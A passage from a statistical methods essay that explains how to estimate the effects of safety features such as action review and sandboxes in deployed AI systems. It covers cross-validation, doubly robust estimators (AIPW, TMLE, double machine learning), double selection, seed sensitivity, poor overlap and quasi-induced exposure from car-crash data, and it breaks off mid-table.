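Here J is the number of candidates, n is the number of records and p is the share of records in each held-out fold. λ can be any positive number, and C(λ) is a constant that depends on it. The last term allows for the extra error from choosing among candidates. It grows only with the logarithm of their number, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies it by 2.4, and 2.4 times as many records would cancel the increase. This is why the method's supporters want large libraries of candidates. A similar bound applies to weighted combinations if each set of weights on a fine grid counts as a candidate.

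The result requires that the records be independent draws from one population and that the outcomes and predictions be bounded, as probabilities always are. The number of candidates may grow with the number of records, but no faster than some fixed power of it. The bound applies to candidates fitted to the training folds, which are slightly smaller than the full dataset.

Even when the conditions hold, the bound only compares the chosen model with the others in the library. If every candidate models risk as a straight line and the true relationship is curved, the best of them is still wrong. The bound also applies to errors in predicting failures, not to errors in the estimated effect of a feature.

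### Folds and losses for deployment records

Deployment records rarely meet the independence condition. One developer may contribute thousands of records, and failures in that developer's systems resemble each other for reasons nobody recorded. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, say that the way data is split should depend on what will be new when someone uses the model. If 30 people provide 600 brain recordings, a claim about new people rests on 30 independent units.

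Suppose forty developers contribute 250 records each. Half of the developers have a failure rate of 1% and half have 5%, and nothing else in the records explains the difference. One candidate model always predicts the average, 3%. The other finds the developer with the most similar profile of tools and settings and predicts that developer's failure rate.

When records are assigned to folds at random, the matching model always matches a developer to itself, because the developer's other records are in the training folds. The mean squared error of the predicted rates is about 1.3 squared percentage points for the matching model and 4 for the average, so the matching model predicts better. If all of a developer's records go into one fold, the matching model has to use a different developer, whose rate is wrong about half the time. Its error rises to about 9, and the average predicts better.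 Only the second comparison is relevant to predicting failures at a new developer.

The group held out in cross-validation may need to be larger than a single developer. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found that models tend to make errors on the same inputs when they share similar algorithms or training data. It also lists a shared foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt for specific tasks) as a source of correlated errors. If 50 products run on three foundation models, an analyst who wants to generalize to a fourth has only three independent units, and no method of cross-validation can make up for that, however many products and records there are.

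**Rare failures** can leave some folds with no failures at all. If 20 failures are assigned at random to ten folds, there is a 79% chance that at least one fold gets none, and that fold can't be used to test how well a model predicts failures. Stratification avoids this by dividing the failures and the uneventful records separately, so that each fold gets two failures. If all of a developer's records have to stay in the same fold, an even division may be impossible.

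Rare failures also limit how complex the candidates can usefully be. Phillips and colleagues suggest measuring the information in a dataset by its effective sample size, which is the number of records or five times the number of failures, whichever is smaller. The action-review example has 330 failures, so its effective sample size is 1,650. When the effective sample size is small, they advise more folds and simpler candidates. *Improving Efficiency and Power in Small Rare-Disease Trials* (2026) gives similar advice for small medical trials. It adds that the analysis plan should fix the random seed and the order of the participants before splitting, so that nobody can choose the folds after seeing the data.

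**The loss** matters as well. The share of correct predictions is useless here, because a model that never predicts failure would be right 99.8% of the time in the action-review example. Squared error gives the same penalty to a prediction of 1 per 1,000 where the true rate is 2 as to a prediction of 9 where it is 10. Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, penalizes the first error about seven times as heavily, so it suits an analyst who cares about rate ratios. *Super Learner* (2026), a tutorial for medical researchers, recommends log loss for well-calibrated probabilities. For rare outcomes it lists the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks failures above uneventful records. That score would not change if the model overstated every failure rate tenfold, so it is a poor choice when the rates themselves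 go into the estimate.

With random folds, an analyst may fit a statistical model to September's records and score it on March's. If developers keep releasing new versions of an AI system and the aim is to predict failures under the next one, the folds should follow the calendar. The analyst fits each candidate model to January through June and scores it on July, then fits it to January through July and scores it on August, and so on. But if the aim is to learn what a feature did in past deployments, calendar folds may wrongly reject a model that describes the past well, because conditions later changed. The oracle result also doesn't cover calendar folds, since it assumes that all the records come from one unchanging population.

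### The winner's score

Analysts can use cross-validation to choose a model or to assess one. The statistician Mervyn Stone was the first to separate the two uses clearly, according to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*. An analyst who uses the same scores for both overestimates the chosen model's performance.

Varma and Simon measured how much cross-validation understates a classifier's error when the same cross-validation is used to choose the classifier's settings. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 random variables unrelated to the classes, so any classifier would be wrong 50% of the time on new samples. For each dataset, they tried many settings of a classifier and kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error. That error averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and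 41.7% for another. In more than a fifth of the datasets, it was over 20 percentage points too low.

Each score depends partly on luck, so choosing the lowest favors settings that got lucky. If ten equally good settings had independent scores, each as likely to be too low as too high, the lowest would be too low 99.9% of the time. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, add that noisy scores can lead to a worse choice of model. They consider low variance in the scores at least as important as a lack of bias.

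**Nested cross-validation** separates choosing a model from assessing it. The analyst sets aside an outer fold and runs the whole procedure on the rest of the data, including an inner cross-validation that picks the winner or sets the weights. The analyst then scores the resulting model on the fold set aside, and repeats the process for each outer fold. This takes a lot of computing, since 20 candidates with five outer and five inner folds need 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 model fits by Baygin and colleagues' formula. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) used this five-by-five design to avoid an optimistic score when choosing among many ways of predicting life outcomes.

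In Varma and Simon's simulation, nested cross-validation raised the first classifier's average error estimate from 37.8% to 54.2%, slightly above the true error. They attribute the excess to fitting each model on 39 samples instead of 40, but the data were random, so the true error is 50% at any sample size. A more likely cause is that their outer loop left out one sample at a time. The sample's own class was then always in the minority, 19 to 20, which biased the classifier toward the wrong class. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) finds that nesting does not remove this bias. Stratified folds that hold out equal numbers from each class would avoid it.

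*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that nesting is usually not worth the extra computation. An analyst who only needs to choose a model can tolerate optimistic scores if they are about equally optimistic for every candidate. Reporting how well the chosen model predicts failures requires a score without that optimism.

### Intervals around the score

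Even for a single model chosen in advance, the usual interval around a cross-validated score is too narrow. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated datasets with 90 observations and 1,000 predictors, four of which affected the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the model's true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%.

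The usual formula treats the errors on different records as independent. But each record helps to fit the models that predict the records in other folds, so the errors tend to rise and fall together. In this simulation, the formula understated the variance by a factor of 2.65. Bates and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a single run of cross-validation can't give an unbiased estimate of this variance. They propose repeatedly comparing a cross-validated score with the error on a further held-out fold, and using the differences to widen the interval. They call this nested cross-validation too, but it measures uncertainty rather than correcting for the choice of a winner. In simulations with 100 observations and 20 predictors, it cut the share of intervals that missed the true error from 18% to 8%, with intervals 1.23 times as wide.

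The problem shrinks as datasets grow. In one example, a linear regression with 20 predictors, the usual intervals performed poorly until there were about 400 observations.

Bates and colleagues also prove that, for linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average accuracy of models fitted in the same way to other datasets from the same population. It provides little information about the accuracy of the particular fitted model.

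### Good predictions and a bad estimate of the effect

Choosing a model by how well it predicts failures can remove a variable needed to estimate a safety feature's effect. In a last invented example, business and individual customers account for equal numbers of tasks, and the feature cuts failures by 10% for both.

| Customers | Tasks with the feature | Failures per 1,000 with it | Failures per 1,000 without it |
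|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 90% | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| Individual | 10% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Customer type strongly predicts having the feature but only weakly predicts failure. Adding customer type to a model that already includes the feature lowers the log loss by only about 0.02%. Estimating the extra coefficient adds error that outweighs this gain on average until there are about 320,000 tasks. With 200,000 tasks, cross-validation will therefore usually favor the model without customer type, which is the better model for predicting failures.

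But that model compares 1.062 failures per 1,000 tasks with the feature (0.9 × 1.08 + 0.1 × 0.90) to 1.02 without it (0.1 × 1.20 + 0.9 × 1.00). The rate ratio is 1.04 instead of 0.9, so a feature that prevents a tenth of failures looks slightly harmful. This is the same error as dropping a confounder because it isn't significant. A penalized regression might keep customer type but shrink its coefficient, which would leave part of the bias.

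This happened because the loss function counts only errors in predicting failure. A model that predicted which tasks have the feature would readily select customer type, since the shares are 90% and 10%. Targeted learning and double machine learning use such a model alongside the model of failures.

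## Estimating the feature's effect after flexible modelling

Targeted learning and double machine learning both use two models. A propensity model estimates the probability that a task has the feature, given its confounders, and an outcome model predicts failure from the feature and the confounders. Both can be flexible algorithms or ensembles such as the Super Learner. The analyst then combines the two models so that a mistake in one has a limited effect on the estimate.

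### Why an outcome model alone leaves bias

With only an outcome model, an analyst can predict each task's probability of failure with and without the feature, then compare the two averages. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate. Li, Mccoy and colleagues (2025) warn in *Targeted Deep Architectures* that training a model purely to predict often gives biased estimates of causal quantities. The model that ignored customer type is an example.

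More data may not make a plug-in estimate's confidence interval more reliable. Karim separates the estimate's sampling variation from the average error in the model's predictions. Sampling variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, but the errors of flexible models usually shrink more slowly. If they shrink in proportion to 1/∛n, having 100 times as many records reduces the standard error by a factor of 10 but the bias by a factor of only 4.6. The bias more than doubles relative to the standard error, so a 95% interval contains the true value less often.

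### Augmented inverse probability weighting

Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) starts from the outcome model's predictions and adds a correction based on that model's errors. For each task, let A be 1 if the task had the feature and 0 if not, let Y be 1 if the task failed and 0 if not, and let X be its confounders. The propensity is g(X), and the predicted failure probabilities are m₁(X) with the feature and m₀(X) without it. The estimated failure rates are:

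rate with the feature = average over all tasks of { m₁(X) + [A / g(X)] × [Y − m₁(X)] }

rate without the feature = average over all tasks of { m₀(X) + [(1 − A) / (1 − g(X))] × [Y − m₀(X)] }

In the formula for the rate with the feature, m₁(X) is the plug-in prediction, which the analyst calculates for every task, including those that lacked the feature. Y − m₁(X) is the residual, the gap between the actual outcome and the prediction. Multiplying by A removes the residual for tasks without the feature, because nobody observed how they would have done with it. Dividing by g(X) gives the remaining residuals more weight so that they also represent the removed ones. In the invented action-review example, one in five low-risk tasks had review, so each of those reviewed tasks gets a weight of 5, representing itself and four similar tasks without review.

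Suppose the outcome model for that example is badly wrong because it leaves out risk. It predicts the crude rates for every task, 1.7 failures per 1,000 with review and 1.6 without it. The propensity model correctly gives the probability of review as 0.8 for high-risk work and 0.2 for low-risk work.

| Work | Action review | Failures | Predicted failures | Difference | Weight | Weighted difference |
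|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | With | 160 | 136 | +24 | 1.25 | +30 |
| Low-risk | With | 10 | 34 | −24 | 5 | −120 |
| High-risk | Without | 80 | 32 | +48 | 5 | +240 |
| Low-risk | Without | 80 | 128 | −48 | 1.25 | −60 |

The weighted differences for reviewed tasks add up to −90. Divided by all 200,000 tasks, this is a correction of −0.45 per 1,000, which lowers the estimated failure rate from 1.7 to 1.25 per 1,000. For unreviewed tasks the total is +180, a correction of +0.90 per 1,000, which raises the estimate from 1.6 to 2.5. These corrected rates match the standardized rates from the original example, with a ratio of 0.5. Without the weights, the correction would be zero for both groups, because the outcome model is right on average within each group.

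AIPW also works when only the propensity model is wrong. If the outcome model has the right rate for each risk group, the differences are all zero, and the estimates stay at 1.25 and 2.5 even if the propensity model gives every task a propensity of 0.5. Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because it is consistent if either model is right. If both models ignore risk, every weight is 2, the differences cancel, and the estimates stay at the misleading 1.7 and 1.6. An operator that randomizes review knows the propensities, so its estimates are consistent even if the outcome model is wrong.

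### Why the errors multiply

In practice, both models are usually somewhat wrong. The bias in the estimated rate with the feature is then:

bias = average over all tasks of { [(estimated g − true g) / estimated g] × (estimated m₁ − true m₁) }

Each task's term in the bias is the propensity model's relative error multiplied by the outcome model's error, so the bias is small if both errors are fairly small. The table shows this for the failure rate with review, whose true value is 1.25 per 1,000. Both models' errors halve from each row to the next.

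| Predicted rate (high-risk, low-risk) | Estimated propensity (high-risk, low-risk) | Plug-in estimate | AIPW estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70, 1.70 | 0.70, 0.30 | 1.70 | 1.47 |
| 1.85, 1.10 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| 1.925, 0.80 | 0.775, 0.225 | 1.36 | 1.27 |

The plug-in estimate's bias falls by a factor of 4, from 0.45 to 0.11, and AIPW's by a factor of 12, from 0.22 to 0.02.

If both models' errors shrink in proportion to 1/∛n, their product shrinks 21.5-fold with 100 times the data. The standard error shrinks only 10-fold, so the bias matters less as records accumulate. Karim gives the general condition that the product must shrink faster than 1/√n. This happens, for example, if each model's error shrinks faster than n to the power −1/4. Many flexible algorithms can meet that standard under suitable conditions, though an analyst can't confirm it from a single dataset.

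The estimated rate is the average of the values in curly brackets across tasks, and its standard error is the standard deviation of those values divided by √n. For the logarithm of the rate ratio, the analyst divides each task's two values by the corresponding estimated rates, subtracts one result from the other, and divides the standard deviation of these differences by √n. In the invented example, this gives a standard error of 0.13 and a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.64 for the rate ratio.

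This formula leaves out the errors of the two models because it assumes their product is negligible. It also assumes that tasks are independent. One correct model is enough for the estimate to approach the truth in large samples, but the usual argument for this standard error requires both models to approach the truth, so double robustness doesn't extend to the interval.

### Cross-fitting and double machine learning

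A flexible model's residuals are too small on the records used to fit it. AIPW builds its correction from the residuals, so the correction can also be too small. For example, Karim estimated the effect of a heart catheter on the risk of dying within 30 days, using data on 5,735 critically ill patients. The typical residual was 0.30 for patients whose records were used to fit the outcome model and 0.42 for held-out patients. The average correction was 0.7 percentage points with the fitted records and 1.4 with the held-out ones.

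Cross-fitting splits the records into folds, as cross-validation does, so that no record is used to fit the models that generate its own predictions. The analyst fits the propensity and outcome models to all the folds but one, then uses them to calculate the contribution of each record in the remaining fold. The analyst repeats this for every fold and averages the contributions over all the records to estimate the feature's effect.

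Double machine learning combines cross-fitting with formulas, such as AIPW, in which small errors in the models have almost no first-order effect on the estimate. Karim shows that double machine learning and cross-fitted AIPW are the same estimator of a treatment's average effect if they use the same folds, predictions and limits on the propensities.

He also tested coverage on a benchmark with 747 infants and 50 simulated sets of outcomes with known true effects. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect 90% of the time for AIPW without cross-fitting and 99% of the time with it. The cross-fitted intervals were about 30% wider. With only 50 sets of outcomes, 90% is not clearly different from 95%, so the test doesn't show that cross-fitting corrected undercoverage.

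### Targeted maximum likelihood estimation

Targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE) changes the outcome model's predictions instead of adding a correction at the end. Ross, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing targeted minimum loss/maximum likelihood estimators*, explain the construction. For the failure rate with review in the invented example, it works like this:

1. Fit an initial outcome model. Here it again predicts 1.7 failures per 1,000 for every task.
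2. Shift all the predictions by one number, chosen so that the weighted residuals add up to zero. With the weights, reviewed tasks stand for 200,000 tasks with 1.25 × 160 + 5 × 10 = 250 failures. The residuals therefore cancel at 1.25 per 1,000, a shift of −0.45.
3. Average the updated predictions over all tasks, which gives 1.25.

The same steps raise the rate without review by 0.90, to 2.5. AIPW and TMLE give identical estimates in this simple example, but they can differ when the predictions vary between tasks or the update takes another form.

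Ross and colleagues recommend making the shift on the logistic scale, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. AIPW estimates can fall outside that range. Suppose the outcome model predicts 2 failures per 1,000 for a group of tasks, and the propensity model estimates that 5% of them were reviewed when 10% were. If none of the reviewed tasks failed, the correction is −(0.10 / 0.05) × 2 = −4, and AIPW estimates a failure rate of −2 per 1,000 for the group. Ross and colleagues attribute TMLE's better performance in small samples to its keeping predictions in range. Karim also sees this as a reason to use TMLE when failures are rare, but adds that keeping an estimate in range doesn't by itself make the inference better.

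### Double selection

Double selection, which Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen proposed in 2014, uses two models to choose confounders. It relies on the lasso, a regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to zero.

1. Run a lasso that predicts failure from the candidate confounders.
2. Run another lasso that predicts which tasks have the feature from the same candidates.
3. Fit an ordinary regression of failure on the feature and every confounder that either lasso kept.

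This largely solves the earlier problem, in which an analyst dropped a confounder because it was not significant and coverage fell to 73%. That confounder's correlation with the feature was 0.7, which is nearly ten standard errors from zero with 100 records. The lasso for the feature would therefore almost always keep the confounder, and coverage would be close to 95%.

The procedure still misses confounders that are weakly related to both failure and the feature. In a linear model where the feature has no effect and the confounders are unrelated to each other, dropping a confounder whose coefficient is t standard errors from zero in both regressions biases the estimated effect by t²/√n standard errors, where n is the number of records. With 400 records and t = 2, the bias is 0.2 standard errors. Five such confounders that bias the estimate in the same direction create a total bias of one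 standard error, which reduces the coverage of a 95% confidence interval to 83%. With 10,000 records, the same five would hardly matter.

But the lasso needs a heavier penalty when there are more candidates, because more of them look useful by chance. With 4,000 candidates, it may often miss confounders that are four standard errors from zero. If both lassos miss five of these in 10,000 records, the estimated effect is biased by 0.8 standard errors. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, found in simulations that bias could be substantial with these numbers of records, candidates and confounders. They also drew smaller samples from two large economic datasets and compared the estimates with those from the full data. The biases were substantial even when observations far outnumbered candidates, and they depended heavily on the penalty.

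They found that the lasso is most likely to drop confounders that vary little, such as a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" for very few records. Deployment logs contain many of these, such as whether an agent can write to a live database. The condition such a variable records can greatly increase the risk of failure in a small number of tasks, and the lasso can still drop the variable.

Wüthrich and Zhu consider double selection a real improvement on a single lasso, but they recommend checking whether the estimate changes under a heavier penalty and adding confounders that theory or earlier research suggests. If there are fewer candidate confounders than records, they suggest an ordinary regression on all of them, with standard errors designed for many variables. In their simulations, this regression gave unbiased estimates and accurate coverage, with somewhat wider intervals. Like the fixed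 analysis, their advice involves choosing confounders from existing knowledge and keeping them whatever the data suggest.

### Evidence from comparisons

As of October 2026, no published study appears to use these estimators to measure the effects of safety features in deployed language-model systems. The evidence comes from medicine, economics and simulations.

A large competition at the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference tested researchers' methods for estimating effects, using data generated from hypothetical observational studies. In the automated version, each team wrote one script to analyze 7,700 datasets, according to *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), which reuses the competition to test a language model's data analysis. *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (2017) reports the results for 30 competitors, some of whom analyzed datasets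 by hand. The most consistent finding was that methods that modelled the outcome flexibly did better overall. This supports using flexible models rather than guessing the model's form, but it is not specifically evidence for doubly robust estimators. Ranking methods on generated data also can't show whether deployment logs record the right confounders.

In a September 2026 comparison, Karim examined how much the choice among AIPW, TMLE and double machine learning matters. He used them to estimate the effect of quitting smoking on weight in 1,566 smokers, of whom 403 quit, and fitted the propensity and outcome models with the same five algorithms throughout. He also included double cross-fitting, which fits the two models to separate folds.

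| Fitting scheme | AIPW formula | TMLE |
|---|---|---|
| No cross-fitting | 3.32 kg | 3.33 kg |
| Cross-fitting | 3.38 kg | 3.39 kg |
| Double cross-fitting | 3.37 kg | 3.36 kg |

The six estimates differ by at most 0.07 kg, while their 95% intervals extend about 0.9 kg on either side. Cross-fitting changed the estimates more than the choice between AIPW and TMLE did, but neither changed them much. Karim attributes the close agreement partly to good overlap, since the data contained comparable quitters and continuing smokers. The agreement doesn't show that the estimates are right, because all six adjust for the same recorded confounders and would share any bias from a missing one.

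*Adaptive debiased machine learning using data-driven model selection techniques* (van der Laan, Carone and colleagues, 2023) describes a method aimed at narrower intervals, which learns a simpler model from the data and applies the correction within it. Suppose an operator introduced a feature region by region, and region has no effect on failures. Region strongly predicts having the feature, so adjusting for it produces extreme propensities and wide intervals without removing any bias. If the method learns to leave region out, the interval is narrower.

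The theory covers cases in which the learned model settles on a fixed simpler model that contains the truth. Selection only needs to find a close enough approximation, not exactly the right variables. The paper acknowledges that such gains often mean giving up uniform guarantees, which hold across all the situations an analyst might face. If region does have a small effect on failures, close to the limit of what the data can detect, the narrower interval may have the coverage problem that Leeb and Pötscher described.

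### Results that depend on the random seed

Cross-fitting assigns records to folds at random, and algorithms such as random forests also make random choices. Software controls both through a number called the seed, so two analysts who use the same data and method but different seeds will get different estimates. Karim ran one cross-fitted AIPW program on the smoking data with 20 seeds, and the estimates ranged from 3.27 to 3.56 kg, a wider spread than the differences between methods. *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* (2023) finds that, in examples from economics, the random split determined whether an estimated effect was statistically significant.

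An analyst can also exploit this variation. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) describes a statistician who follows a prespecified method, changes the seed, finds a significant effect and submits that result. In Karim's smoking data, the standard deviation of the estimate across seeds was 0.08 kg, or about 0.16 standard errors. The highest estimate from 20 seeds would typically be 0.3 standard errors above the average. That could move an estimate from 1.7 to 2.0 standard errors away from zero, lowering its p-value from 0.09 to just below 0.05.

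*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) recommends repeating the whole procedure with different splits and reporting the mean or median estimate, with a standard error that includes the variation between splits. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) proves that, for the estimators it studies, every additional repetition reduces the variation due to splitting. In the catheter data, which used 100 repetitions, the median estimate stayed within 0.1 percentage points of its final value from the 7th repetition onward for double machine learning and from the 54th for double cross-fitted AIPW. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability* proves that averaging each algorithm over many random subsamples of the data also makes its predictions more stable.

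Repeating the sample split makes the result less arbitrary, but it doesn't guarantee better coverage. Karim cites simulations by Ellul and colleagues in which taking the median over 50 splits gave lower coverage than using a single split when the set of algorithms was less flexible. An analysis plan should fix the number of repetitions as well as the method, so that nobody stops when the median looks favorable.

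### Few deployments and rare failures

Double robustness is a property of large samples. In *Improving Longitudinal Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Target Trial Emulation*, Limozin, Seaman and Su (2026) make this point about a study of HIV treatment in which 76 of 491 eligible women started the treatment, and only 29 were still taking it and still in the study at the last visit. With so few women on treatment, small errors in the propensities can become large errors in the weights. A safety feature that few developers adopt, and even fewer keep through several releases, would produce similarly sparse records.

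Cross-fitting reduces the data available to fit each model, even when the sample is already small. On Karim's infant benchmark, double cross-fitting fitted each model to only 249 of the 747 infants. Its typical error was about 0.73, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the other schemes, although it also used a different number of folds. With the same split, a regulator comparing 60 medical devices would fit each model to only 20 of them.

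Limozin and colleagues propose choosing weights that directly make the groups match on confounders. In their simulations, this made TMLE more accurate when the model behind the weights was wrong. This method can't make up for comparisons missing from the data, but the analyst may notice the problem if the algorithm fails to find suitable weights.

Rare failures make weighted estimates unstable even when there are many records. Suppose the operator in the invented example had reviewed only 1% of low-risk tasks, or 1,000 out of 100,000. Assume also that the propensities are correct and that high-risk tasks fail at their usual rate. At 0.5 failures per 1,000 low-risk tasks, there is a 61% chance that none of the reviewed ones fails, and any failure among them gets a weight of 100.

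| Failures among reviewed low-risk tasks | Estimated failures per 1,000 with review | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

The true rate is 1.25. In the more likely case, the estimate is too low and the interval excludes the true rate. The standard error comes from variation between contributions, and there is almost none among 1,000 reviewed low-risk tasks without a failure. The interval is therefore narrow when the data contain the least information about low-risk work. TMLE has the same problem because it uses the same weights.

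### Features that nearly every system has

As a feature becomes standard, few systems without it remain for comparison. If failures vary about as much with the feature as without it, the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to 1/g + 1/(1 − g), where g is the share of systems with the feature. This sum is 4 when half of all systems have the feature and 51 when 98% do, so an analyst would need about 13 times as many records at 98% to get the same precision.

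Karim tests the methods under poor overlap by comparing participants in a job-training program with a general-population sample that barely resembles them (2,675 people in total). His estimates of the program's effect on annual earnings were all negative but varied widely: −$833 for AIPW, −$1,284 for double machine learning, −$5,186 for cross-fitted TMLE and −$14,629 for a method that uses only the propensities. The 95% interval for double machine learning, −$2,278 to −$291, is too narrow to reflect this disagreement.

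Analysts often cap the propensities, for example at 0.025 and 0.975, so that no record gets a weight above 40. But the cap makes the correction incomplete. In a group where 99% of systems have the feature, each system without it should have a weight of 100. The cap lowers that weight to 40, so AIPW removes only 40% of the outcome model's error for that group. In one of Karim's runs on the job-training data, the cap applied to 2,093 of the 2,675 people.

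Trimming instead discards records with extreme propensities. When Karim kept only people with propensities between 0.05 and 0.95, 16% of the sample remained, and double machine learning gave +$484, with an interval from −$1,229 to $2,196. Keeping only those between 0.10 and 0.90 gave −$27. The trimmed estimates apply to a different, much smaller group, and the intervals are calculated as if that group had been fixed in advance, when in fact the data determined who was in it. An operator that trims its records should say which tasks the result covers.

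A narrower estimand is often more useful. If 98% of systems have a feature, a regulator may want to know whether the other 2% should add it. This only requires comparing the 2% with similar systems that have the feature. Those are plentiful, so no system gets an extreme weight, though the number of failures among the 2% still limits precision. Estimating what would happen if the 98% dropped the feature is much harder, because the 2% have to represent all the rest.

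Some software changes the estimand without making this obvious. A common version of double machine learning assumes that the feature has the same effect everywhere. If the effect varies, it weights the tasks in each group in proportion to g × (1 − g), where g is the share of the group's tasks that have the feature. Tasks in groups where g is about half therefore get the most weight. Suppose the operator reviews 95% of high-risk tasks, where review prevents 2.0 failures per 1,000, and 50% of low-risk tasks, where it prevents 0.5. High-risk tasks are half of all tasks but get only 16% of the weight, so the estimate is 0.74 failures prevented per 1,000 tasks instead of the average across all tasks, 1.25.

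Xu and van der Laan (2026), in *Adaptive Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Mean Potential Outcome*, estimate the average outcome under a rule, such as reviewing every deletion. They model how the effect varies with the confounders instead of dividing by propensities. In their simulations with poor overlap, the method had smaller errors and better coverage than AIPW or standard TMLE. It estimates the intended quantity if the model of the effect is right, but where overlap is poor, the data provide little information for checking that model.

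### Features that always ship together

If developers always release two features together, the records can't separate their effects. Suppose some systems have both action review and a sandbox, the rest have neither, and systems with both fail half as often as comparable systems. The records would be the same whether review halved the failure rate and the sandbox did nothing, or the reverse, or each cut failures by 29%, since 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5.

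The sandbox predicts review perfectly, so if an analyst adjusts for it as a confounder, every propensity is 0 or 1 and AIPW divides by zero. This error at least makes the problem visible. If the analyst leaves the sandbox out, the estimate for review is precise but includes the effect of both features. A lasso may keep either of two identical columns, so its selection is not evidence of which feature works.

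The analyst can estimate the combined effect of the two features, which is enough for a buyer who can only get both. If 5% of systems have only one of the features, those systems provide nearly all the information for separating the effects, and the analyst should find out why they have only one. A developer that removed the sandbox because its agents do unusually risky work would be a poor comparison, while one that lost it for a week because of an unrelated software fault would be a much better one.

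## The case for relying on a natural comparison

If an unrelated fault switches off the sandbox for a week, that week is a good comparison with the weeks around it because the same agents do the same kind of work for the same customers. The sandbox is the only known difference. Researchers call this a natural experiment.

Analysts who look for natural comparisons think a good one matters more than a good model, because it also balances confounders that nobody recorded, which a model can't adjust for. Karim's tests support this view, since the choice of estimator mattered little in the smoking data, where the two groups were similar, and a lot in the job-training data, where they were not.

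### Quasi-induced exposure

Researchers who study car safety often don't know how far each vehicle has driven, so they can't calculate its crash rate. Quasi-induced exposure avoids this problem by using one type of crash to measure exposure to another. For example, automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision ahead is imminent, should prevent striking crashes, in which the car hits the vehicle in front. It should have little effect on struck crashes, in which another vehicle hits the car from behind, so the number of struck crashes can indicate how much the car drives in traffic.

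PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) gives the formula. PARTS is a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

ratio = (striking crashes with the feature / struck crashes with the feature) / (striking crashes without it / struck crashes without it)

Suppose vehicles with automatic braking had 300 striking crashes and 600 struck crashes, and vehicles without it had 500 of each. The ratio is (300 / 600) / (500 / 500) = 0.5, so automatic braking appears to halve striking crashes.

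Mileage cancels out of the formula. If vehicles with automatic braking drive 20% more, they have 20% more crashes of both types, and the ratio stays the same. Anything else that changes both counts in the same proportion also cancels, such as police in one state recording only half of minor collisions. PARTS calls the result an odds ratio, but it equals the rate ratio if struck crashes are proportional to exposure.

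The ratio is wrong if automatic braking affects struck crashes. If it cuts them by 10%, the equipped vehicles would have had 600 / 0.9 = 667 struck crashes without it, and the true ratio is 300 / 667 = 0.45. If it raises them by 10%, the vehicles would have had 600 / 1.1 = 545, and the true ratio is 0.55. In general, the true ratio is the calculated one multiplied by the feature's effect on struck crashes (0.9 and 1.1 in these examples). Automatic braking could raise struck crashes because an abrupt stop gives the driver behind less time to react, or it could cut them because the collision warning that comes with it may lead people to brake earlier and more gently.

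Struck crashes also can't correct for a difference that affects only striking crashes. Suppose people who buy automatic braking are more attentive and would have 20% fewer striking crashes even without it, but other drivers hit them as often as anyone else. Their attentiveness then accounts for a factor of 0.8 in the calculated ratio of 0.5, and the braking accounts for the remaining factor of 0.625. Automatic braking therefore prevents 37.5% of striking crashes, not the 50% implied by the ratio.

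### What PARTS found

The main PARTS dataset covers about 98 million vehicles of 168 models, from model years 2015 to 2023, and 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. Researchers at MITRE, the organization that runs PARTS, matched the two sources by vehicle identification number. They used struck crashes as the control for every feature and adjusted for characteristics of the driver, vehicle and conditions, including the driver's age and gender.

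| Feature | Crashes it should prevent | Estimated reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Striking the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting and injuring a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |
| Lane departure warning only | Running off the road, no other vehicle involved | 2% | −0.5% to 4.7% |
| Warning and lane keeping | Same | 5.3% | 3.1% to 7.4% |
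| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering | Same | 4.4% | 1.3% to 7.4% |

The estimated effect of automatic braking also depends on crash severity. It was 55.3% for crashes with a moderate or worse injury and 41.8% for crashes with a serious or fatal injury. For each estimate, the researchers limited the striking crashes to that severity but kept struck crashes of every severity, because those are used only to measure driving. The estimates include both crashes that braking prevented and crashes that it made less severe, and the method can't separate the two.

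### Checking the control crashes against mileage

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tests whether automatic braking affects crashes in which the vehicle is struck. Nine carmakers supplied odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles, taken from dealer visits or the vehicles' data connections. Each carmaker chose one small SUV model and one pickup truck model. The researchers linked 279,993 of these vehicles to crashes. This table gives the researchers' counts and the rates and ratios calculated from those counts.

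| | With automatic braking | Without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven (billions) | 66.8 | 23.7 | |
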